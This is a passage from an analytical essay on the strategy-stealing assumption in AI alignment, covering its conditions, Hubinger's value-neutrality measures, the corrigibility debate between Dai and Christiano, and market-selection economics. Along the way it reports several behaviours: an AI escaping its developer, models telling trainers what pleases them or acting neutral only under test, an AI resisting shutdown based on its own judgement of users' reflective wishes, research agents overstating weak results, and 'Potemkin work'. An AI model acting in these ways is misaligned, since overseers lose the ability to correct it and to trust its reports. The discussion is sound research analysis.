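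Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. But he finds it plausible enough to use as a default, and he thinks looking for exceptions is productive. Someone who worries about a particular strategy then has to explain what prevents humans from using a version of it, and each explanation points to a problem people could work on.

### What has to hold

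*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay probably by the alignment researcher Mark Xu, explains the argument with hedge funds. A fund with $1 million accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. If the competitor tripled its money every year while the fund only doubled what it had left, the competitor would overtake it in under six years. But the fund can split its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 and have each copy the competitor. All ten should then earn about the same, so the original fund keeps about 90% of the money.

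This works only if the market treats the ten funds alike and the $900,000 can be divided into nine parts, each as effective as the competitor. The original fund must also know what the competitor is doing and be able to do the same, and all ten funds must aim to make money. The argument about AI depends on the same conditions holding for influence in general.

Symmetry is probably the least realistic premise. A company that owns the only port on a coast can charge everyone else to use it, and a rival can copy everything about the company except its ownership of the port. Taylor admits that her model leaves out such facts. Everyone in her games can take the same actions, whereas in reality the best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one has. She suggests thinking of an action as a rule for turning one's situation into a plan. Copying "build where your land is cheapest",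 for example, would lead each copier to build in a different place. She doesn't know how to work out such a rule from a rival's policy and leaves the question open.

Money is easy to divide into equal shares, but influence also takes other forms. Suppose unaligned systems hold 1% of the world's wealth, all of it in computer chips. The people who hold the other 99% might have only enough chips to equip ten groups as well as the unaligned systems. Their remaining groups would have to buy chips, which would drive up the price.

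Even estimating the minority's size can be hard. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu imagines an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million and uses unethical practices to gain on the fund by a factor of two every year. Starting with 10,000 times less money, the employee would need about 13 years to catch up. But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which other funds would pay for, so Xu thinks this person may carry closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. Starting from 10%, catching up would take little more than three years. Similarly, an AI that escapes from its developer would look much weaker than it is if we counted only the money it controls, because it also takes its trained parameters, which may have been very expensive to produce.

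People can't copy an unaligned AI's strategies if they don't know what those strategies are. The AI would often have reason to hide its methods, as hedge funds do, and it might use methods that people couldn't think of. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives this lack of knowledge as one of the two main reasons copying could fail. It presents interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside AI systems, as a way to learn enough about an AI's strategies to copy them.

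People may also know a strategy but be unable to carry it out. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through huge numbers of possible continuations, which no human player can do even after reading a full description of the method. More detailed knowledge can make up for a lack of ability. A fund that knows only that its competitor trains a model on market data can't do much without engineers of its own. With the competitor's code and data, it could run the same program without understanding it. Conversely, a very able fund might need no more information than "do whatever makes the most money".

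An alignment tax is a failure of this kind. Alder's owners know how fast Birch's manager is, but their own manager can't keep up. If every aligned group grows more slowly than the unaligned group it copies, having 99 aligned groups doesn't help, because they all fall behind. The strategy-stealing argument assumes something close to bar (b), equal performance at equal cost, and offers a way to get from there to bar (c), so it gives no reason to be relaxed about bar (b).

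The argument also assumes that the competitors all want more influence, at least for now. People wouldn't want to copy an AI that turns its resources into paperclips, but they don't need to. If humanity accidentally gave such an AI 10% of its power and the AI used all of it on paperclips, humanity would lose only that 10%. The other 90% is in danger only if the AI finds ways to increase its influence, and people would usually want to increase theirs too. The essay concedes that this isn't always so, because what counts as power depends on what one values. For example, an AI might gain from a world without humans, but humans wouldn't.

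Taylor's theorems also require a prize of fixed size. A toy model from the online debate illustrates what can happen otherwise. Two players each own half of a galaxy, and they compete for a second galaxy by burning some of what they own. If one burns *a* and the other burns *b*, the first ends up with

(½ − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

galaxies. The only choice at which neither can do better by changing its own amount is for both to burn a quarter of a galaxy. Each then wins half of the second galaxy and finishes with three quarters of a galaxy in all. Neither has gained on the other, but a quarter of everything is gone. People disagree about whether a race into space would be so wasteful. Some think that a very small fraction of one's resources would be enough to send probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would bring little advantage.

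Finally, the members of the majority have to stay together. This condition is easy to miss because Taylor treats a coalition as if it made a single decision. In the game with the red and blue choices, the three players could get 2.5 coins between them, but two of them would do better by dropping the third. If those two choose one red and one blue, as the opposing pair does, whichever colour the dropped player chooses becomes the more popular one. Each pair then gets 2.5 coins and the dropped player gets nothing. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), a team at DeepMind, found that alliances are generally fragile in games where many players compete for a fixed total, since members who would all gain from an alliance can still have a reason to defect. Agents that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning failed to form alliances, but they did better once they could make contracts with each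 other.

Theorem 2 is only about the coalition's total. The original three get 2.5 coins in total whether or not one of them ends up with nothing, and humans with aligned AI could likewise hold 99% of all influence while most humans hold none. This matters for gradual disempowerment because the drivers and clerks who lost their jobs to AI managers may have no capable AI and few resources of their own, so a strategy for investing large sums would be of little use to them.

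### Copying the planner instead of the plan

In the discussion under his post, Christiano replied that people might not need to know an AI's plans if they could copy how it finds them. An unaligned AI works out which resources are worth having and how to get them. An equally able aligned AI could work out the same facts, or equally useful ones, without looking at what its rival does. This is much closer to the board-game argument, in which the first player never watches the second. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* similarly suggests that even if people would never want to carry out a strategy, such as killing everyone, they might still be able to copy the patterns of thought that let an AI come up with a clever way to do it, and use them for something else.

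Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in these debates, doubted that this would work. An unaligned AI plans for a definite long-term goal, he argued, but the aligned AI Christiano has in mind has no such goal of its own. It follows the wishes of users who may not realise which resources matter. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would look for plans that help with a wide range of long-term goals. He thinks the users' wish could be as general as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

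Dai's counterexample was a game of chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was getting the better position, but his only remedy would be to hand every decision to an AI of his own that played simply to win. If he insisted on approving each move for reasons he understood, he would lose. The reply therefore reduces the need to know what a rival is doing, but only for people who have an AI that plans as well as the rival does and that they trust to act for them. The next section covers whether an AI can serve all goals equally well.

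### From theorem to assumption

Strategy-stealing has not been proved for real-world competition, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. The board-game proof is about two players who take turns, so it doesn't cover the competition Christiano describes. Taylor built the game in Theorem 1 for the proof, and few real competitions resemble it. Theorem 2 is more general, but it requires a symmetric game, a fixed prize and knowledge of the other players' policies, and none of these conditions holds reliably in the real world. The theorems do support the weaker intuition that when success depends mainly on one resource that everyone can gather in much the same way, a large group should be able to keep its lead. The group may not have to copy anyone, because the good strategy will often be obvious.

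One commenter accepted nearly all of Christiano's exceptions but argued that so many exceptions make the assumption more or less totally false and not worth anyone's time. However, the size of the exceptions matters more than their number. Suppose humans could copy everything an unaligned AI does except for one strategy. If that strategy made the AI's influence grow only slightly faster than theirs, humans who started with 99% of all influence could keep their majority for centuries. If it made the AI's influence grow much faster, they could lose their majority within a decade. Neither Christiano's post nor Taylor's theorems estimate this difference in growth, so they can't show that the exceptions are small enough to ignore.

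Dai also objected to the word "assumption". He thought Christiano was really proposing the goal of making the assumption true, which would be a good goal only if copying got people most of what they want and making the assumption true were not too hard. Otherwise, he suggested, people might do better to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI, or to have the world's governments coordinate to prevent it. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, this AI would lead to an acceptable outcome", and that he would be happy to have another name for the goal. The difference affects when intent alignment counts as solved. Someone who takes strategy-stealing as a premise can treat bar (c) as met once aligned systems are good enough, but if it is a goal, they still have to find a way to meet bar (c).

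## What the argument requires of the AI system

Suppose each of the 99 human groups in the strategy-stealing argument has an AI that obeys it. The groups will keep their 99% of all influence only if these AIs serve them as well as the unaligned AI serves its own goal. Christiano gives an extreme case in which every smart AI wants paperclips, whatever its makers intended. Building a very smart AI would then be an excellent strategy for people who like paperclips, and nobody else could copy it. In a milder case, an AI will pursue any goal people give it but is much better at some goals than at others. People whose goals it is better at then gain influence relative to everyone else, even though everyone uses the same AI.

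A claim about competitors therefore becomes a requirement on a single AI system, which must be as good at pursuing what its principals want as at pursuing any other goal. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, developed this version of the idea in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). In the discussion under the post, he separated two questions he had been treating as one: whether an AI can copy other agents' strategies, and whether one AI, copied many times to work for people with many different values, would help them all equally well. He expects the answers to match in practice. Copying a working system will usually be easier for developers than designing a new one, so he thinks most early AIs with broad human-level ability will be much alike. Any bias in the shared design would then affect everyone at once.

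### Value-neutrality

Hubinger thinks of an AI as an objective plus an optimisation procedure, which finds actions that achieve the objective. He calls the procedure value-neutral if giving it to everyone would leave the distribution of resources among their objectives unchanged. To measure this, he adapts a formula that Alex Turner and colleagues devised to measure an AI's impact on the world:

neutrality(*f*, *Y*) = stdev { *V<sub>y</sub>*(*f*(*y*)) − *V<sub>y</sub>*(no-op) }, taken over all *y* in *Y*

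Here *Y* is a set of objectives, and *f*(*y*) is the policy that procedure *f* produces for objective *y*. *V<sub>y</sub>* is the expected value of a policy for *y*, in units that make different objectives comparable, and "no-op" means doing nothing. The difference is what *y* gains from the procedure, and the standard deviation measures how unevenly the gains are spread across objectives. If three objectives gain 10 units each, the standard deviation is zero, which means the procedure is perfectly neutral. If they gain 18, 9 and 3, the average gain is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 6.2.

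People who oversee an AI may be unable to see why a competitive strategy is good, and the AI may struggle to justify it to them. Hubinger suggests that they could still let the AI pursue such a strategy if they could reliably verify its neutrality, meaning that its way of choosing strategies favours no goal over another.

Hubinger offered the formula as a starting point, and commenters soon found problems. Some goals are impossible to achieve, so if *Y* includes both making paperclips and making perpetual-motion machines, every competent procedure will look biased towards paperclips. A deceptive model might also behave neutrally only during the test. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the model, not its output, but he conceded that a model that plans ahead could still cheat. Another commenter doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an AI's optimisation procedure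 from its objective.

Hubinger's second attempt, *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), measures how strongly a system optimises for a goal instead of how much the goal gains. He uses a quantiliser, an imaginary agent that ranks possible actions by how well they serve a goal *U* and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it does roughly as well as someone who draws ten actions at random and takes the best. For a model *M*, let *q<sub>M</sub>* be the fraction at which the quantiliser does just as well as *M*. The model's optimisation power, in bits, is

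opt<sub>*U*</sub>(*M*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *q<sub>M</sub>*

Each extra bit halves the fraction of random actions that would do at least as well. Suppose a company trains one model to raise profit and another, by the same method, to improve its customers' lives. If the first scores 12 bits and the second scores 6, the first does about as well as the best of 4,096 random actions, and the second about as well as the best of 64. Hubinger calls a training method compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of these scores is small across all the goals people might want their AI to pursue. For the two goals in this example, the standard deviation is 3 bits.

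Because the measure ranks actions against each other, it can compare hard goals with easy ones. Hubinger also suggests excluding goals for which a higher-ranked action brings no improvement, which rules out perpetual motion. The distribution of random actions favours simple policies, and a policy that serves a complicated goal usually has to contain a description of that goal. Good policies for complicated goals are therefore rarer, so a system that finds one gets extra bits, as a commenter noticed. Without a correction, a system that was worse at complicated goals could appear neutral. Hubinger agreed that the measure should allow for the length of the goal's description.

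Neutrality is a different requirement from a low alignment tax. A low tax means that an aligned system does a job about as well as an unaligned one, whereas neutrality means that one design does different jobs about equally well. Suppose every AI, aligned or not, is good at raising profit and poor at improving customers' lives. The tax could be zero for both jobs, and people who care about customers would still lose influence to people who care only about profit.

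### How easily measured goals gain influence

Hubinger illustrates the danger with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Suppose Pichai has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it. He wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at achieving his other aims, he might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that this will undermine those aims. Or he might realise it but have little choice, because Google's competitors use similar systems. The AI obeys him in both cases, so Hubinger considers this requirement relatively independent of intent alignment, at least in a naive version.

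*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains why an AI might be lopsided in this way. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap by searching through far more strategies than people can.

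Suppose Alder's owners want higher profit each quarter, and also want their customers to be better off ten years from now. The firm could make 1,000 different changes to its prices and contracts. A hundred of them improve the service, and each adds £10,000 to quarterly profit. Ten exploit customers, for instance through a contract that renews itself at a higher price, and each adds £50,000. The other 890 have no effect. A human manager who tries ten changes at random will find one improvement on average, and has about a one in ten chance of finding an exploitative change. An AI manager that can predict the profit from all 1,000 and adopts the ten most profitable will adopt all ten exploitative changes and none of the improvements.

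This AI manager might be completely loyal. If it knew that a contract would harm customers, it would tell the owners. But profit figures arrive within weeks, while the effects on customers take years to appear and are hard to separate from everything else that happens to them. The owners could also tell it to reduce complaints, but customers who have given up don't complain. Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by noticing them and improving their measures. He thinks finding better measures will eventually be too hard for human reasoning, so people will have to leave that to trial and error too, which will need its own easily measured target.

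Birch's owners want only profit, so the same lopsided AI suits them. If firms like Birch start with half of all influence and its growth rate is 0.1 a year higher for them than for everyone else, they will have about 73% after ten years.

Christiano later described more precisely what makes some goals hard to train for. He calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check also learns to report it correctly. For example, Alice's next words are accessible because people can wait to hear them. A model that predicts those words well probably also represents her thoughts somehow, but her thoughts may not be accessible, because the trainers have no record of them to compare with the model's answers.

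Trainers could ask the model about Alice's thoughts and reward answers that are plausible and consistent. But a model could earn that reward either by putting the information it has learned into words or by predicting which answer will please its trainers. Once its predictions are good enough, the second policy will earn at least as much reward as the first. Christiano thinks it may also be simpler, so training could easily produce it.

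This matters for strategy-stealing because people who want to flourish need to know which plan would leave them in a truly good position, which may be inaccessible, while an unaligned AI needs only some accessible goal that benefits from gathering influence. Christiano's example of such a goal is total reward over the next 50 years, which a model might learn as an extension of total reward over the next 50 minutes.

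The story about Alder seems to conflict with another of Christiano's examples, a company that makes every decision by running experiments on easily checked metrics. He expects this company to ruin its code, lose its customers' goodwill and become unable to hire, because it would use up every resource it couldn't measure. If so, short-sighted profit-seeking shouldn't win for long, but an unaligned rival need not be short-sighted. It could pursue an easily specified goal using everything it knows, including facts that nobody can check. An AI that wanted to maximise Birch's wealth in 50 years would protect the firm's reputation for as long as doing so served that goal, and no longer.

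Some of this is a failure of intent alignment. Christiano presents the scenarios in *What failure looks like* as the most important problems if people fail to solve intent alignment, and a model that tells its trainers whatever pleases them is misaligned. But a manager that admits it can't tell whether a contract will be good for customers is aligned, even though it can do little to advance that goal. A commenter asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell an AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it understands the others. Alder's owners could give that order and their manager would follow it, but they would then forgo growth that Birch's owners accept, so the order would have the same effect as a recurring tax.

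### Corrigibility and long-term planning

Even an AI that was equally good at every goal could lose if its users gave it the wrong ones. This objection of Wei Dai's builds on his doubts about copying a rival's planner, and it runs as follows:

1. People make many mistakes about how to get what they ultimately want, such as neglecting a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop.
2. A corrigible AI respects its user's short-term wishes, including mistaken ones.
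3. An unaligned AI plans for its own long-term goal with superhuman skill, and can take advantage of the user's mistakes.
4. The user with the corrigible AI therefore falls behind.

Dai concluded that there is a fundamental tension between corrigibility and long-term competitiveness. He saw no justification for treating successful strategy-stealing as the default until someone explained how an AI could have both. Christiano has himself described a version of this difficulty, in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design anyway and see what happens, or reject everything they don't understand and permanently give up many things their AI could do.

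Christiano replied that Dai was reading "short-term wishes" too narrowly, since they include the general wish for flexible influence. He also meant the user's preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking it over properly. "Short-term" describes what these preferences are about, such as having money or staying in control next year, but the user can rank those outcomes by what they lead to. Another participant had worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would give people junk food, because they like the taste and avoid it only for their health. On Christiano's reading, the AI wouldn't do this. If users would agree on reflection that a rival is gathering more useful resources than their own AI is, then their AI serves them better by gathering those resources too.

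Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a particular bug. He suspected that the vague term let Christiano mean narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano said that the narrow versions were meant as steps in training, and that the AI people finally used would draw on the judgement of an even smarter AI.

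Dai's other point was about control. As he understood it, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had originally wanted corrigible AI so that a person could always press the off button. Dai pointed out that if an AI thought its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it would resist the user's actual attempt to turn it off, even if it was wrong. Christiano accepted that "staying in control" has to mean staying in control as the user would understand it on reflection. He argued that a well-calibrated AI that chose to resist correction would be right on average, but allowed that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard.

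In a later discussion of the subject, Dai asked whether preferences on reflection might themselves be inaccessible. Christiano agreed. These preferences depend on how good a situation really is, and people may be unable to train an AI to report that kind of judgement.

Christiano's reply deals well with mistakes about means, but a narrower form of Dai's objection still applies to mistaken corrections. Alder's owners don't have to know that land near a future port will be valuable, because they can ask for influence in general and their manager can find the land. But suppose they order the manager at their Monday meeting to sell it. The manager can obey, and the firm will lose money, or it can refuse because it predicts that they would change their minds on reflection. If it refuses, the owners remain in control only in the sense that the manager has judged them correctly, and they have no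 independent way to check whether it has.

How much owners lose when their managers obey them depends on how often they overrule the managers and how often they are wrong to do so. A manager can explain itself first, which should prevent some of the mistakes. If the remaining mistakes opened only a very small growth gap, a large majority could still last for centuries. In a short contest that one bad order could decide, owners might lose far more by keeping the off switch. Neither Dai nor Christiano estimated the loss, and "fundamental" seems too strong a word for a tension that could turn out to be very small.

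### Present systems on checkable and uncheckable work

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether Christiano's measurement scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim that any of its objections is decisive. The post summarizes the scenario as relying partly on the premise that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Researchers can look for such a gap in present systems.

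AI agents have already beaten human experts in several experiments on research tasks that a computer can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that include optimising language models at the level of GPT-2 and using weak models to train stronger ones. Kirgis and colleagues then tested agents on research without an automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, processors for its experiments and full web access. The human researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

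The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They scored best on originality, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them based on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets. They presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

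Lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the failure. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents had evidence that something was wrong, but they didn't respond to it well and mostly just added caveats. This fits Christiano's claim that some tasks require understanding and can't be done by trial and error, but it gives less support to the idea that the relevant facts are inaccessible.

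Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. A larger difficulty is that open-ended research is harder to measure than scored tasks, takes longer, and has a higher standard for success. A cleaner test of neutrality would give one system pairs of tasks that skilled people find equally hard, with only one task in each pair scored automatically.

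AI-written papers have sometimes done better with reviewers who didn't know their origin. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and that reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Acceptance is an easily checked stand-in for good research, so a system that optimised for acceptance could get more papers accepted without doing better research.

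Some researchers think poor motives explain part of the gap. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes "Potemkin work" by AIs that try to do well only in ways people can easily verify. It expects such AIs to be too little help on crucial safety and strategy problems, and suggests that sloppy work probably harms safety research more than it harms capabilities research. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy, and calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation". Both papers offer arguments, not measurements. If they are right, solving intent alignment would close part of the gap, because an AI that really tried to help would also work hard where nobody could check. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent less than half their credit and stopped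 with hours to spare, although their papers didn't meet their own standard. They may not have tried hard enough, or they may have misjudged how much time and money they had left.

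## Failures that come from what actors value and refuse to do

Suppose researchers had solved every problem in the previous sections, so that aligned AI cost no more than other AI, performed as well, and was as good at improving customers' lives as at raising profit. Alder's owners could still lose to Birch's, because the two sets of owners want different things from equally good managers.

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete, and distinguished two competitive disadvantages that people often confuse. One comes from pointing an AI at a goal, and is the alignment tax that technical research tries to reduce. The other comes from the goal itself, as when Alder loses business because its owners forbid lying. Carlsmith thinks this distinction is the cleanest way to explain why gradual disempowerment can still look frightening to people who imagine alignment solved.

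Carlsmith also separates the work from the values that direct it. Parents who can't fight can still protect their children by hiring a guard, even if the guard doesn't love the children. He has little doubt that human workers will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, but human values might still compete if excellent AI workers served them and the values themselves were not a handicap.

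### Limits on means

Birch hides brake faults from inspectors, but Alder refuses to. A rule against lying removes some of Alder's options, so if nobody else reacts to the rule, it can't improve the firm's best possible result.

How much worse Alder does than Birch depends a good deal on inspections and fines, not only on Alder and its manager. Suppose hiding faults saves Birch 4% of its costs each year, and inspectors catch it one year in ten. A fine of 20% of its annual costs would average 2% a year, leaving Birch 2% ahead. A fine of 50% would average 5% a year, so an honest firm would do better.

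The same asymmetry could appear in a conflict between AI systems. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that AI defending a society must obey the law, while hostile AI can break it. The attacker might also need to win in only one domain, if winning there is enough for a takeover. The paper recommends several layers of defence, but concludes that the balance is uncertain and that the danger could remain even if alignment were technically solved. The legal handicap seems the easier part to fix, since governments already let police and soldiers do things they forbid to everyone else.

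Other people do often react to a rule, and their reaction can offset the disadvantage of following it. A haulage firm that never lies may win contracts over a slightly cheaper firm, provided customers know that it never lies. In the discussion after Carlsmith's talk, a listener suggested that markets might reward goodness in this way. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Honest firms therefore do well if customers with money care about honesty. Drivers who would like an employer that doesn't threaten them have much less money behind their preference, so it has less effect on the market.

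Carlsmith also worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. People who copied it would keep their influence by doing the things they had wanted to use it to prevent. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but he thinks this is too little evidence about the range of possible political strategies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, part of that success came from the state's need for willing workers, a need that AI would remove.

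### Recklessness about catastrophe

Christiano's eighth way for strategy-stealing to fail is recklessness. Some actors will risk destroying everything to get ahead, and a small group can have reason to do so even if it fears extinction as much as everyone else.

Suppose a shortcut, such as releasing a powerful system without testing it, has a 1% chance of ending the world. A group that now holds a share *s* of the future and wants to maximize its expected share breaks even if the shortcut raises its share to *s*/0.99. A group with 1% has to reach only about 1.01%, but a group with 99% would have to reach 100%, so it can never gain from the shortcut. Avoiding extinction is a public good, and the majority bears most of the burden of providing it while the minority benefits just as much.

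An unaligned AI might not share humans' risk from a catastrophe. For example, a pandemic that killed every human would do no direct harm to an AI that could maintain its own hardware.

Copying a strategy that risks ending the world makes things worse. If 99 human groups and one AI each took an independent 1% risk of ending the world every year, the world's chance of surviving one year would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If only the AI took the risk, the world would have about a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, and the AI would have gained influence in the futures where it did. The majority therefore can't win by matching the AI, but refusing to match it still leaves the majority exposed to the risk the AI creates. Christiano suggests that people might suppress unscrupulous actors instead of competing with them.

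The share formula also doesn't account for recklessness. It describes how two groups divide influence but not whether any influence will remain, so humans could hold a 99% share until everyone died.

### Spending now or saving for later

The eleventh and last item on Christiano's list is that people want things besides long-run influence, such as good food, free time and a decent house. An AI that wants paperclips in the distant future can use all its resources to get more. Christiano accepts that this may give unaligned AI "a one-time advantage", but doesn't think it changes the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing.

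Suppose an AI has 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it. Humans have the other 99%, invest a tenth of that for the long run and spend the rest. Humans have then invested 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI 1%, so the AI has 1/10.9 of the total invested, or about 9%. If both funds grow equally fast from then on, the AI's large gain in share happens only once, and its share stays at about 9%.

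Now suppose that everyone's resources earn 10% a year, that the AI reinvests the whole return, and that humans reinvest a tenth of theirs. The AI's resources grow by 10% a year and the humans' by 1%. The two sides are level when

99 × (1.01/1.10)<sup>*T*</sup> = 1

which takes about 54 years. Humans save a tenth in both versions, but saving a tenth of what they own loses ground once, while saving a tenth of what they earn loses ground every year.

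In a middle case, humans could spend nine tenths of their return in the first year, which is 8.91 units, and never raise their spending after that. The 10% return on 89.1 of their 99 units would cover that spending forever. The other 9.9 units would grow at the full 10%, as if people had set them aside at the start.

| How humans spend | AI's share after 25 years | after 54 years | after 100 years |
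|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths of each year's return | 8% | 50% | 98% |
| The same amount every year | 5% | 9% | 9% |

Christiano's "one-time" is therefore accurate only for people whose spending levels off as they get richer. Demand for things like food does level off, which supports his claim. But people also compete for status and the best land, and spending on these usually rises with wealth.

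Wei Dai doubted that the advantage would arise only once, and thought a single loss might be bad enough. People might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long run far more weight. If they had set aside a thousandth of their resources instead of a tenth, they would have invested about 0.1 units against the AI's one, and the AI would hold 91% of everything invested for the future. Christiano replied that he does worry about people who don't understand or don't care about the long run, and about AI giving them new opportunities to ruin it.

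A fixed level of spending also helps only those who own enough. Suppose a driver has lost his job to Birch's manager and has £100,000 saved. At a 10% return he earns £10,000 a year, but he needs £15,000 to live and can't cut back, so he runs out of money in the twelfth year. The 99% in the example is an average over people like him and people like Alder's owners.

### What markets select for

Economists have studied a similar question since at least the 1950s, when Milton Friedman suggested that traders who forecast badly would gradually lose their money to traders who forecast well. This idea is now known as the market selection hypothesis. In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of it for traders who are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in any allocation where nobody can gain without someone else losing, only discount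 factors and beliefs determine who survives. A discount factor measures patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.97 values a benefit next year at 97% of the same benefit now.

Their result covers complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. It also needs a limit on the total amount there is to consume. Under those conditions, people keep trading until the following holds for any two of them, *i* and *j*:

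β<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *p<sub>i</sub>* *u<sub>i</sub>*′(*c<sub>i</sub>*) = *K* × β<sub>*j*</sub><sup>*t*</sup> *p<sub>j</sub>* *u<sub>j</sub>*′(*c<sub>j</sub>*)

Here β is the discount factor, *t* is the number of years, *p* is the probability that the person gave in advance to the events that happened, *u*′(*c*) is the value to that person of a little more consumption, and *K* is a constant. If β<sup>*t*</sup>*p* shrinks faster for *i* than for *j*, then *u*′(*c*) must rise for *i* relative to *j* to keep the two sides equal. This relative rise has no limit, so *i* eventually has almost nothing left to consume.

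In the simplest case, where the same chances apply every year, each person has a survival index:

*s* = ln β − *D*

*D* measures how far the person's beliefs are from the truth. It is the average difference between the logarithms of the true and believed probabilities. Anyone whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, meaning that their consumption tends to zero.

Suppose an event happens in half of all years. One trader correctly gives it a 50% chance and another gives it 60%. The second trader's *D* is ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and the mistaken one has 0.97, their indices are about −0.041 and −0.051, so the mistaken trader vanishes despite being more patient.

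Attitude to risk doesn't appear in the index, so in this model an AI would gain no lasting advantage over humans just by being more willing to gamble, but it would by being more patient. If people value each doubling of their consumption equally, the difference between two indices is also the difference in growth rates. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would then gain on equally well-informed humans with a discount factor of 0.97 at about 0.02 a year, and overcome a 99% majority in about 225 years. Under these preferences, the advantage that Christiano describes as one-time recurs every year.

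Very little of this applies directly to a world with advanced AI. Blume and Easley found that the conclusions can fail in incomplete markets, where people's payoff functions can affect who survives. Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a contract that pays out after human extinction, so a reckless actor doesn't have to pay the market price for the risk it creates.

The limit on total consumption also matters. If the economy keeps growing, a person's consumption grows at roughly (*r* − ρ)/γ a year, where *r* is the rate of return, ρ is impatience and γ is how fast extra consumption loses its value as the person gets richer. In the standard model, γ also measures dislike of risk. With a return of 10% and impatience of 2%, consumption grows by 8% a year for someone with a γ of 1 and by 4% for someone with a γ of 2. Their growth rates differ by 4 percentage points even though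 they are equally patient and well informed. Attitude to risk therefore affects the result again in the kind of fast-growing economy that many people expect from AI.

The model also assumes that people always want to consume more, which rules out the fixed spending in the table above, and that nobody steals. Birch would be a very different competitor if it could only trade. Still, the model separates patience from wrongdoing, which people tend to confuse. An AI that is merely patient can win without doing anything wrong, so laws against fraud or violence would not stop it.

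### Drift and reflection

Carlsmith's list of possible handicaps includes caring about value drift, the gradual change of values as agents learn, copy themselves and build successors. Parents who will only leave their business to a child who shares their principles have fewer candidates than parents who don't mind.

Suppose two groups build a new generation of AI every year, and each generation doubles its group's influence. If one group spends an extra month checking that each new system shares its values, its generations take thirteen months instead of twelve. Its annual growth rate is then lower by 0.053, so even if it starts with 99% of the influence, it loses its majority in 86 years. The careless group's values may not win either. If each unchecked generation has a one in ten chance of losing the original values, only about a third of the group's lines of descent will still have them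 after ten generations. The practice of handing power to successors spreads regardless of what those successors value. Similarly, some colonies that broke away from empires went on to spread the parent country's language and law very widely.

A technical tax of exactly zero would make that extra month unnecessary, so part of this problem is a matter for ordinary alignment research. But principals can change too. People who want to protect a faith or a way of life sometimes avoid new ideas or keep their children away from outsiders, and they lose opportunities as a result. A loyal AI can't prevent that loss, because it follows from what they want.

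Reflection can be another handicap. Carlsmith suggests that an actor who never thinks about the suffering its strategy causes could get ahead of one who thinks about it and objects. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano raised the related problem that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thinks this is worse than dropping out of the competition, since the unaligned AI gains those resources, and he said the problem probably belonged on his list.

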